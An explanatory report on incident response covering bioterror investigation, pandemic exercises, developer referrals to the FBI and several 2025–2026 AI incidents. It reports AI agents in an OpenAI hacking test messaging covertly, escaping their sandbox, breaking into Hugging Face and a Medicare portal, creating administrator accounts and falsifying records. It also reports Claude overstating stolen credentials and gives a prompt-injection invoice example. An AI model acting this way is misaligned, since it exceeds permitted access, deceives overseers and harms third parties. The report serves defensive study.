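Doctors often cannot tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak. US policy therefore treats any suspected terrorist use of a biological weapon as real until the attorney general, acting through the FBI, decides otherwise. The FBI leads a formal evaluation of whether a threat is credible and decides with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) whether to open a joint investigation.

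In a joint investigation, detectives and epidemiologists look into the same events for different reasons. Epidemiologists want to know where people caught the disease so that they can treat others who were there. Detectives want to know who else was there. FEMA lists what each should give the other:

| Health officials tell the police | The police tell health officials |
| --- | --- |
| When and where people were probably exposed | Planned interviews and searches that could help to identify the source |
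| Names and birth dates of patients and exposed people | Groups or places that an attacker may be targeting |
| Laboratory results | What investigators have learned about the pathogen and its release |
| Unusual earlier cases | Stolen or discovered laboratory supplies |

Public health and law enforcement officials usually wait to exchange information until one side has confirmed an outbreak or a crime. FEMA wants them to start earlier, since the early days matter most for containing the disease and catching the attacker. This requires trust, because patients may avoid a clinic if they expect it to pass their names to the FBI, and detectives may hold back a fact that would expose an informant.

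Secrecy also conflicts with international rules. The United States must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of confirming certain events, yet FEMA advises officials to coordinate with the attorney general before releasing information about a bioterrorist attack. An official who first encounters this conflict during an attack could easily spend the full 24 hours resolving it.

The immediate priority in a deliberate attack is to save lives and prevent serious injury. In practice, police operations and the care of the public go on at the same time, and the FBI's coordination group includes a FEMA unit that advises on how they affect each other. For example, police may seal off a clinic as a crime scene while patients still need it.

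### What Crimson Contagion found before the pandemic

HHS ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. Two tabletop exercises and a seminar preceded a functional exercise on 13–16 August. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations. Over 35 emergency operations centres took part.

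In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of avian influenza and carry it home. The first US case appears in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case, when the disease was spreading quickly and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die.

Players struggled to work out who could give orders to whom and who would pay, but they had little trouble with the medicine. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concluded that HHS, which was supposed to lead, had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments and no money to reimburse them. HHS and FEMA struggled to keep a common picture of events because they used different information systems. Both sent briefings to the White House, and officials there were unsure which version was official. States didn't know how to ask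 for supplies, or why the government refused some of their requests.

Several of these problems returned within months:

| Finding in August 2019 | Events in 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Officials were unsure whether the Stafford Act could cover a natural epidemic | The president used it nationwide in March, for the first time in a biological incident |
| HHS could not direct other departments | FEMA took over the coordination of the federal response in March |
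| HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared | Congress approved about $8.3 billion in early March, some six weeks after the first US case |
| The country could not make enough masks and other supplies, and imports would fall short | Hospitals rationed and reused masks |
| States did not understand how to request federal supplies | States bid against each other and the federal government |

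Crimson Contagion was less useful as a guide to the first weeks of an outbreak, because players never had to manage them. The equivalent starting point for COVID-19, 47 days after the first confirmed US case, was 7 March 2020. By then the country had already lost much of its chance to find early cases, partly because the CDC's first test kits were faulty. Players also had effective antiviral drugs and a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose, and doctors in early 2020 had neither. The exercise's forecast of 586,000 deaths is well below the 997,083 that the CDC had counted by 15 May 2022, but the diseases and the periods differ, so the comparison is a poor measure of the scenario's quality.

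Critics argue that the government ignored the warning it had. HuffPost relayed a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. The head of preparedness at HHS signed his covering message to the final report on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States. That was too little time to build mask factories, but officials could have agreed on a single briefing for the White House or settled with their lawyers whether the Stafford Act applied, since both tasks need only a few meetings.

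In *Biodefense* (2021), GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the findings of earlier after-action reports with the COVID-19 response and concluded that preparedness could be strengthened. The government has since made some improvements. HHS had complained that the 2017 annex did not explain how the government would organise itself under HHS. The 2023 edition gives several models for doing so, with and without a disaster declaration. The pandemic probably contributed more to this change than the exercise did.

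Other problems remained after both. Under the 2023 annex, help between agencies still usually falls under the Economy Act, which requires the requesting agency to pay. HHS had found that it could not afford this arrangement. The annex's section on allocating scarce medical supplies was still an empty placeholder, almost four years after an exercise in which supplies ran short.

### Munich and Pegasus

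The virus in Crimson Contagion was natural, so players had no attacker to look for. In March 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, ran a harder tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference. Nineteen senior leaders and experts from four continents discussed a fictional pandemic that spread for 18 months, infected more than three billion people and killed about 270 million. Late in the exercise, they learned that the virus was engineered and that terrorists had released it.

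Participants concluded that the world needed a better system of graded warnings, and that each country should decide in advance which warnings would make it act. They also saw a gap in investigations. The World Health Organization studies natural outbreaks and the UN secretary-general can investigate alleged biological attacks, but neither has a clear mandate when nobody knows whether an outbreak is natural or an attack. The US arrangement for joint investigations deals with the same uncertainty domestically.

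In the scenario, a country that acted early also had far fewer deaths than one that kept its economy open. The organisers wrote that outcome into the story, so it isn't evidence that acting early works, though it may well be realistic.

The UK's Exercise Pegasus tested a whole government and spread its main days over six weeks, whereas Crimson Contagion ran for four consecutive days. Ashley Dalton, then a health minister, told Parliament that it was the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. According to Dalton (2025), every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local resilience forums (the partnerships of councils, police and health services that plan for emergencies), businesses and academics. The main days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. After each three-week gap, participants had to pick up a response that had moved on in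 their absence, as happens in a real epidemic.

Some weaknesses had already shown up in Exercise Solaris, a tabletop exercise that helped the organisers design Pegasus. Seventeen local resilience forums took part, and *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government trade magazine *The MJ*, reported that they complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources. American states had made similar complaints in 2019, which suggests that local officials face these problems whatever the national system.

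Pegasus used a single disease, though UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) records the government's view that the lessons would apply to others. A minister told the House of Lords that the government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026 and promised a report on the whole exercise that winter (Hansard, 2026). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a UK-wide exercise at least every three years and for reports on all civil emergency exercises to be published within three months. Many participants will have waited a year to read what went wrong in the autumn of 2025, although the government could argue that the three months began only after the recovery phase.

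Ministers used early findings from Pegasus in the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026. The accompanying announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, lists new services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of testing supplies, a draft law that ministers could introduce for a range of pathogens, and a review of how organisations share data. It doesn't identify which of these came from Pegasus and which from the pandemic itself. The government says the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not assign operational roles. Readers will have to wait for the full report on Pegasus to learn how well participants carried out their roles in the exercise.

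### How much help a model gives

These plans apply whether or not an AI model helped the person who caused an outbreak. Whether AI developers need a role in them depends partly on how much models help, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The strongest test on beginners is a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks and let half of them use AI models as well as the internet. About 5% of the AI group finished the core tasks, against about 7% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is weaker evidence about the models available now.

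Results from knowledge tests are more worrying. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields. The trial suggests that good answers don't give beginners practical skill, but people who already have that skill may benefit much more from them, which a trial with novices can't measure.

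Developers should therefore prepare more for a few capable users than for many incompetent ones. This is harder, because a capable person with bad intentions asks many of the same questions as a vaccine researcher.

### From a suspicious conversation to the FBI

If a developer's monitoring software flags an account whose owner has spent several evenings asking about a dangerous pathogen, the developer could take five steps, each with its own threshold.

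A trained reviewer reads the conversation. A mistake here does little harm, though a stranger has now read somebody's private messages. If the reviewer can't find an innocent explanation, the company preserves the records before its normal deletion schedule removes them. It should keep the usual logs, the account and payment details, the network addresses, and any answers that the safeguards blocked. Investigators need the blocked answers to work out what the person learned as well as what the person asked.

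The company then suspends the account, or at least stops the model from discussing biology with this user. Investigators in cyber cases sometimes prefer to leave an account open and watch it, but that is much harder to justify in a biological case because the model might provide the one answer the person lacks. If the FBI wants the suspect to remain unaware, the company can present the interruption as a routine fault while it talks with the FBI, but its playbook should not allow the model to keep helping the suspect.

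The next step is referral to the authorities, which is the hardest step to undo. Dangerous users are so rare that even very accurate software will mostly flag innocent people. Consider a hypothetical service with 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. The software catches nine of them and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 of the others. More than 99% of its 1,009 alerts concern innocent people. If reviewers then clear 95% of the innocent users and none of the guilty ones, 59 cases are left, and about one in seven is real.

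The company could reasonably refer all 59, given the harm a single attack might do. But it would be referring about 50 people who had done nothing wrong to the FBI, some of them probably scientists or novelists. Without the human review, it would refer a thousand, and agents might stop reading its reports carefully. These numbers are invented, but any developer should do the same calculation with its own error rates before it sets a threshold.

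A workable rule would combine several signs, such as a stated wish to harm people, an interest in avoiding detection, and evidence that the person has access to a laboratory or is trying to buy materials. One sign would be enough if it pointed to an imminent attack. Dangerous knowledge alone should not be enough, because every graduate student in virology has it.

Finally, the developer helps investigators. It names one person the FBI can call at any hour, explains what investigators can and cannot learn from its records, and searches for linked accounts when it receives a lawful request. Its biologists can tell agents whether the model's answers were correct. That affects how urgent the case is, because a person who followed wrong advice may be further from success than they appear from the conversation.

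### Where a referral can go astray

In the United States, a developer would naturally report to the FBI, because only the FBI may lead the evaluation of a biological threat. Each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. The annex mentions the private sector as a source of information about threats, but its five main channels for recognising a deliberate incident are air sensors, the FBI's own evaluation, doctors and laboratories, disease surveillance, and calls among White House staff and agencies. A developer's report would therefore have to enter through the FBI, which would assess it alongside every other tip.

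Health officials need the information too. If a report names a pathogen and a city, the CDC could quietly ask hospitals there to look out for unusual cases. FEMA's list of what the police should share would allow this, but somebody at the FBI has to recognise that a chat record belongs on that list. The developer can help by starting the referral with a one-page summary of the disease, the place and the dates, so that a health official can use it.

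The record of a conversation can also mislead doctors, because it shows what somebody asked but not what they did. If patients later fall ill, doctors who have seen the record may test for the pathogen it mentions and be slow to consider others. The CDC should treat the record as a reason to test for that pathogen sooner, not as a diagnosis.

The developer may also first learn of an outbreak from the news. Investigators then approach the company, rather than the reverse, and ask whether anyone had discussed this disease in this region in recent months. That search could return conversations from thousands of worried patients and medical students. It would be fairer and faster to wait until the joint investigation has a probable place and date of exposure, and then search narrowly. However, an epidemic may go unrecognised for weeks, so a company that deletes conversations after 30 days might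 have nothing left to search.

The Stored Communications Act, the main US law on the privacy of stored messages, lets the companies it covers give messages to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Lawyers would have to decide whether the act covers a particular chatbot, and whether a plot that might take a year counts as an emergency. If not, the company could still preserve the records and tell the FBI about them, and agents could ask a court for an order. While agents seek the order, the act lets the government require the company to keep existing records for 90 days, and then for 90 more.

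People whom a company refers by mistake have few protections. They may never learn of the referral, so they can't correct the mistake. A company could reduce the harm by requiring two reviewers to agree before a referral, removing unrelated conversations from what it sends, and asking the FBI to report back on how each case ended. That feedback would also show whether the company's threshold for referral was right, and without it reviewers could repeat the same error for years.

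Firms that make DNA to order hold another part of the evidence. US guidance asks them to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers, and contact the FBI about suspicious orders they cannot resolve. An AI developer may know that a user has asked about a pathogen, while a DNA firm knows that a customer with the same name has placed an odd order. Either fact alone may not be enough to justify a referral, and the two companies cannot see each other's records.

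Reporting a suspicious user to the FBI is probably better than warning the DNA firms directly. The FBI can ask the firms about one customer under legal safeguards, whereas sending a suspect's name to dozens of companies would be unfair to an innocent person and might alert a guilty one. This works only if the developer and the DNA firm both report weak suspicions, so each needs a lower reporting threshold than it would if its evidence had to stand alone. Reporting to the FBI also doesn't cover foreign firms that don't screen their orders, or users whose governments have not assigned anyone to receive such reports.

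An exercise could test much of this cheaply. The organisers of the next exercise like Pegasus or Crimson Contagion could invite an AI developer and a DNA firm, and give each of them one ambiguous record in the first hour without telling either what the other had. The FBI or the British police would receive a report only if a player decided to send one, and health officials would hear of it only if those investigators passed it on. The organisers could then measure how many hours it took for anyone to connect the two records, and check whether that happened before the first patient reached a hospital.

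## How responses went in real incidents of 2025 and 2026

A cyber incident in July 2026 resembled that exercise. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and each company held evidence that the other needed. The companies were in contact on 17 July but did not realise until 20 July that they were investigating the same attack.

Real incidents test a response more fairly than exercises do, because nobody chooses a convenient date or a scenario that suits the playbook. But they are harder to compare, because each organisation decides which parts of its timeline to publish. The main public cases of 2025 and 2026 are cyber incidents, so they do not show how health officials and an AI developer would work together in an outbreak.

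### Espionage through an AI provider's accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with high confidence that the group responsible, which it calls GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

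Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign reached, closing accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

Anthropic limited the harm by closing accounts one after another, but this could have alerted the group while other accounts were still open. The group could also have moved to another company's model, which Anthropic could not have seen from its own records.

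The two-month wait mattered less to the organisations Anthropic had warned privately than to everyone else. Even in November, other companies could do little with the report, because it contained no technical traces, such as server addresses, that they could look for in their logs. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these during an investigation, and it could still have passed them to other defenders privately.

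Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. A provider that relies on its model's account of an attack could therefore warn an organisation about a theft that never happened. The playbook should instruct the provider to tell the organisation what the model claimed and ask the organisation to check its own records.

Anthropic isn't known to have followed a written playbook. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to develop internal procedures for incidents, but it hasn't said whether they were ready by September.

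### The College Board's partial shutdown

The College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT university entrance exam, disclosed an intrusion on the evening of Friday, 27 November 2026, the day after Thanksgiving. It reported in its *Security Incident Updates* (2026) that intruders had reached the systems for creating accounts and submitting the CSS Profile, a form that many US colleges use to award financial aid. The intruders saw basic information on some users and in some cases started password resets. The College Board had found no evidence that they reached test scores or exam content.

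The College Board closed the two affected systems and left existing accounts open with fewer functions. It also signed users out, made some of them choose new passwords and added one-time codes at sign-in, according to Otto (2026) in *College Board limits services as it investigates security incident*. An Associated Press story on WFTV, *Nonprofit that runs the SAT*, adds that the organisation disabled accounts with unauthorised activity and emailed their owners.

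The containment was fairly narrow, but it came in the last weeks of the college application season. Students could not submit the aid form, so the College Board asked colleges to be flexible about deadlines. A security team could easily leave colleges off its notification list, because the intruders had not attacked them.

The new passwords caused a second problem because the next SAT was on 5 December. In a later update, the College Board (2026) told students and test staff to make sure they could sign in before arriving at the test centre. A playbook that allows staff to sign out every user should include a check of what those users need to do in the next few days.

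The College Board's preliminary view was that the intruders had used sophisticated AI tools. In NPR's *College Board says hackers likely used AI to access student accounts* (2026), a spokesperson said the incident had the markings of ARTEX, a freely available AI tool. The FBI had warned earlier in November that attackers had been using ARTEX since August, but Otto notes that the bureau had not publicly confirmed a link to this case. Organisations that lose data also have some incentive to describe the attacker as sophisticated.

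Responders didn't need to establish whether the intruder was an AI before acting, because closing the affected systems and ending open sessions would have been sensible against a person too. The answer matters more for judging how fast the next attack might move and whether the intruder could be inside many other organisations.

The College Board has not published when the attack happened or when it discovered it, so outsiders can't tell whether it responded quickly. Its first notice did not mention the police, but by 30 November it had reported the attack to federal law enforcement. It has not said whether its staff used a written playbook.

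### The alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face case is much better documented. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the times of dozens of events, including several that reflect badly on the company's own response.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment. The agents instead began leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages. They eventually got out of the environment by exploiting flaws in that server, and used login details they found online to enter Hugging Face's systems.

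Staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw that an agent was using the messages and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, monitoring software raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

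That advice is easier to understand in a hacking test, where scanning a network can look like part of the assignment, although this assignment did not include OpenAI's own network. If the test had included a written trigger, such as "stop if an agent contacts any machine outside its assigned target", the engineer on call would not have had to judge on a Saturday whether the behaviour was acceptable.

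The package server failed late on 4 July, and another alert followed the next day. Responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline the same day, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software.

This was a quick and careful response to a compromised server, but the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents, which another team had noticed in May. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC that night.

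Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary for security managers, emphasized the response in its title. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

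The criticism is fair for 27 June and 5 July, when responders had the evidence. It is harder to judge what the team in May should have done without knowing how many odd but harmless events it saw in a normal week.

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it has not said whether anyone used the plan in June or July. It is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning model actions that conflict with what the developers intended. The protocol will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart. These are basic parts of a playbook, so the existing plan was probably too general for this kind of incident.

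### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The dates below combine both companies' accounts:

| July 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | OpenAI's agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems over a weekend |
| Early in the week of 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and begins to contain it |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
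| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and the companies connect their investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by combining several weak signals, using software that sorts through security alerts with a language model. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

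One of Hugging Face's repairs was to change its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so an important alert may well have waited for someone to come in. All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on a Saturday or Sunday. An exercise held during office hours would miss this kind of delay.

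Hugging Face published its notice before it had finished checking whether the attack affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution and said it did not know which model the attacker had used. This gave people outside the company information they could act on within days, whereas Anthropic waited two months.

The notice also prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. The breakthrough came three days later, when OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

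Two further clues confirmed the match. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server, and both companies had found the same outside account, which the agents used to store files. Hugging Face's public notice contained neither clue. If the companies had compared technical traces privately on 17 July, they might have made the connection before the events of 19 July, though it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then.

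A playbook could make this comparison routine. When a customer calls about an attack, one responder on each side would share server names, account names and the identifiers of stolen credentials. They could do this without accusing anyone, and each would search their own side's records for the items on the other's list.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The 19 July alert concerned later test runs in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. Monitoring software detected unusual requests at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI, responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

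In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the system where OpenAI stored them. They also took control of more machines and created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. By the early hours of Monday, staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 places where agents had exchanged messages.

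OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for checking an alert would have required staff to stop the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. This would have worked only if someone answered the alert, which is less certain on a Sunday. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time, which would be a form of pre-authorised action.

Besides stopping the agents, OpenAI needed to find every running copy of the models involved. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family. Six days later, they found and shut down one more copy that was receiving little traffic. A runbook for stopping a model needs a reliable list of every place the model runs, and someone should check that list before an emergency. OpenAI is developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company.

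OpenAI mounted a large response only after it had recognised how serious the incident was. It brought in teams from across the company, outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and the teams reported regularly to senior executives.

### What the defenders lacked

Hugging Face's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The responders first turned to leading commercial AI models for help working out what the intruder had touched.

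The models' safeguards blocked the work because the responders had to submit real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

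Hugging Face's main advice to other defenders is to choose such a model, test it and have it ready before an incident. SANS, a security training organisation, gives similar advice. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the broader point that response tools may fail on real attack material. An organisation can check for this in advance by running its tools on the records of an old attack, a test that a tabletop exercise would not include.

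The advice suits a company like Hugging Face, which has the computers and expertise to run models. A small hospital would struggle to follow it. The hospital could instead arrange for a security company to provide the model and staff, or ask its AI supplier to approve named responders beforehand. The second option would still send stolen credentials to an outside company, so the hospital would need to remove or cancel them first.

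According to SANS, the responders also could not distinguish scattered test code from real malicious software, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The rebuild was expensive, but waiting until they could explain every file would have left the company less sure that its systems were safe.

OpenAI's investigators faced a related problem, because agents had tampered with some of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the records it assessed. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would read these records and penalise them for cheating.

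A playbook therefore needs to specify where to store evidence as well as what evidence to keep. The company needs at least one set of logs that the agents cannot change, and responders should check the agents' account of their actions against those logs.

The scale of the incident made careful checking hard. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to work through more than a thousand very long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Other responders will probably have to do the same, so a person should verify any finding used to decide whom to notify or when to restart.

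Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but not about how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI's investigation and repairs were outside its scope, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the researchers' report, although they state that any removals important to their conclusions are marked in the text. The public depends on OpenAI for the times of alerts and shutdowns.

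SANS argues that most playbooks wrongly assume an attacker who pauses between stages, tires of failing and leaves genuine evidence. That claim is broad, given how much playbooks differ, but it does apply to the common advice to keep watching an intruder until defenders have found every way in. On 19 July, each hour of watching would have given the agents access to more of OpenAI's systems.

Hugging Face doesn't mention a written playbook in its notice. It carried out many of the steps CISA recommends, but experienced responders could have done so from memory.

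### Stopping work and deciding when to resume

OpenAI stopped its cyber tests twice in July and set very different conditions for resuming them. Before the restart on 7 July, engineers removed a shared login from new work, blocked the flaws they knew about and restricted what agents could request from the package server. The tests could resume without anyone explaining why the agents were cooperating or showing that they would stay inside the repaired environment, and the agents got out again within about a day.

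The second stop widened over six days. Responders stopped the active test runs on 19 July, then blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut off network access on 20 July. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage, along with models derived from it, and moved the stored copies to restricted storage. Stopping everything on the first day would have been safer, but staff didn't yet know which models were responsible.

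This time, OpenAI requires separate approval for each project before work resumes. Each project must run in a restricted environment, with limits on its network access and instructions, as well as monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cyber tests do not restart automatically. These conditions are much better than requiring only a list of repaired flaws, because they also account for flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI has not published the test a project must pass or said which role approves it.

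Further training pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September, and Anthropic had its own test incidents in 2026. OpenAI's August restriction on Astra allowed work to continue only where it met the stricter security requirements. A condition like this is more informative than a fixed-length pause, which gives engineers time but no assurance that they have found the cause.

Pausing training also does not help people an agent has already affected. They still need to know what it reached, and a company busy with its own repairs can easily put off telling them.

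### 84 days to tell the Australian government

Notification took much longer after a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The 84 days combine two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to become aware of the access, depending on when in August it found out. The information then took another 10 to 40 days to reach the government. Neither OpenAI nor the government is known to have used a written playbook.

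The table keeps the two kinds of delay apart for each incident:

| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to first containment | Detection to notification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | Start date not published | Within about 10 days | Within about 10 days, to affected organisations |
| College Board | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | About 2 to 4 days | 3 days at most | 3 days at most, to law enforcement |
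| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | 8 days | 5.5 hours | 1 day, to Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | Not known | 10 to 40 days, to the Australian government |

OpenAI's 8 days run from the first theft of data from Hugging Face to the 19 July alert. Counting from the theft makes the response look faster, because the company's software had first raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks earlier. On that day the responders needed a clearer rule for when to stop, and better monitoring would not have helped.

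The Medicare case needed both earlier detection and faster notification. Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a 72-hour limit would have sped up notification but not detection. To detect such incidents earlier, a developer has to search old records for similar behaviour whenever it finds that an agent has broken its limits. The Hugging Face investigation could have prompted such a search, since it began on 19 July, before OpenAI learned of the Medicare access. OpenAI's published timeline does not show whether that investigation led to the Medicare discovery.

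The delay of 10 to 40 days is harder to excuse. A company may need time to confirm which system an agent reached and who owns it, especially in another country, but OpenAI could have sent a short first warning before finishing its investigation. That would have let the Australian government check its logs while they still existed.

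## The October 2026 US guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions

When OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the US government had no guidance written for such incidents. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act outside their instructions during training or testing.

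### From the AI Action Plan to the ten practices

The work began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. As Raunak and Cihon quote it, the plan called for adding AI to existing public and private incident response doctrine and best practices, to minimize the damage a failing AI system would do to essential services. NIST was to work with the AI and security industries on standards, response frameworks and equipment for response teams, including the portable kits they take to a site.

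NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026. The agenda included a panel on responsibilities for AI agents, with a speaker from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later. Raunak and Cihon announced two strands of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The October practices cover only one kind of malfunction, which NIST probably dealt with first because of the summer's incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the October document the government's most detailed security guidance on the closed environments in which developers test models.

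*США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the guidance as a common checklist of existing methods with nothing fundamentally new. This description fits most of the guidance's 14 pages, since security teams have long limited access, kept logs and replaced stolen credentials. Its definition of the incident and its advice on models still in training have fewer precedents.

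### Why the agencies write "super intelligence"

The guidance's title refers to AI in general, not only to machines far more capable than people. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to the order's full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order says "super intelligence" better describes what current systems can do, while the newspaper says the aim is to improve the public's opinion of AI.

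Agencies don't have to change older documents, so a company may have one federal playbook on "AI" and another on "SI" covering the same software. The meaning of "SI" could also change. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures must define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. They can be implicit, so an agent can break a limit that nobody wrote down. The actions need not involve a computer intrusion. The National Law Review reports that the agencies' other examples include moving physical equipment without permission,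 contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose a company is testing an agent that pays invoices. A fraudster hides a line of text in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a different account, and the agent obeys. This is a cyber incident but not a control incident, because the fraudster directed the payment. Now suppose the invoice is genuine but exceeds the agent's spending limit, and the agent finds a manager's login and uses it to approve the payment. Nobody told it to do that, so this is a control incident.

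The distinction affects what the company does next. After the fraud, it should look for the fraudster and check other invoices for hidden text. If the agent approved its own payment, there is no attacker to find, and every copy of the agent might do the same when it reaches its limit. The agencies also treat an action as instructed if it comes from hidden behaviour that an attacker planted in the model.

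Responders often won't know which case they are dealing with. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays this objection from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. An investigator can see which login the agent used and what it did, but usually not why. In the invoice example, staff could stop the agent and cancel the login before classifying the incident.

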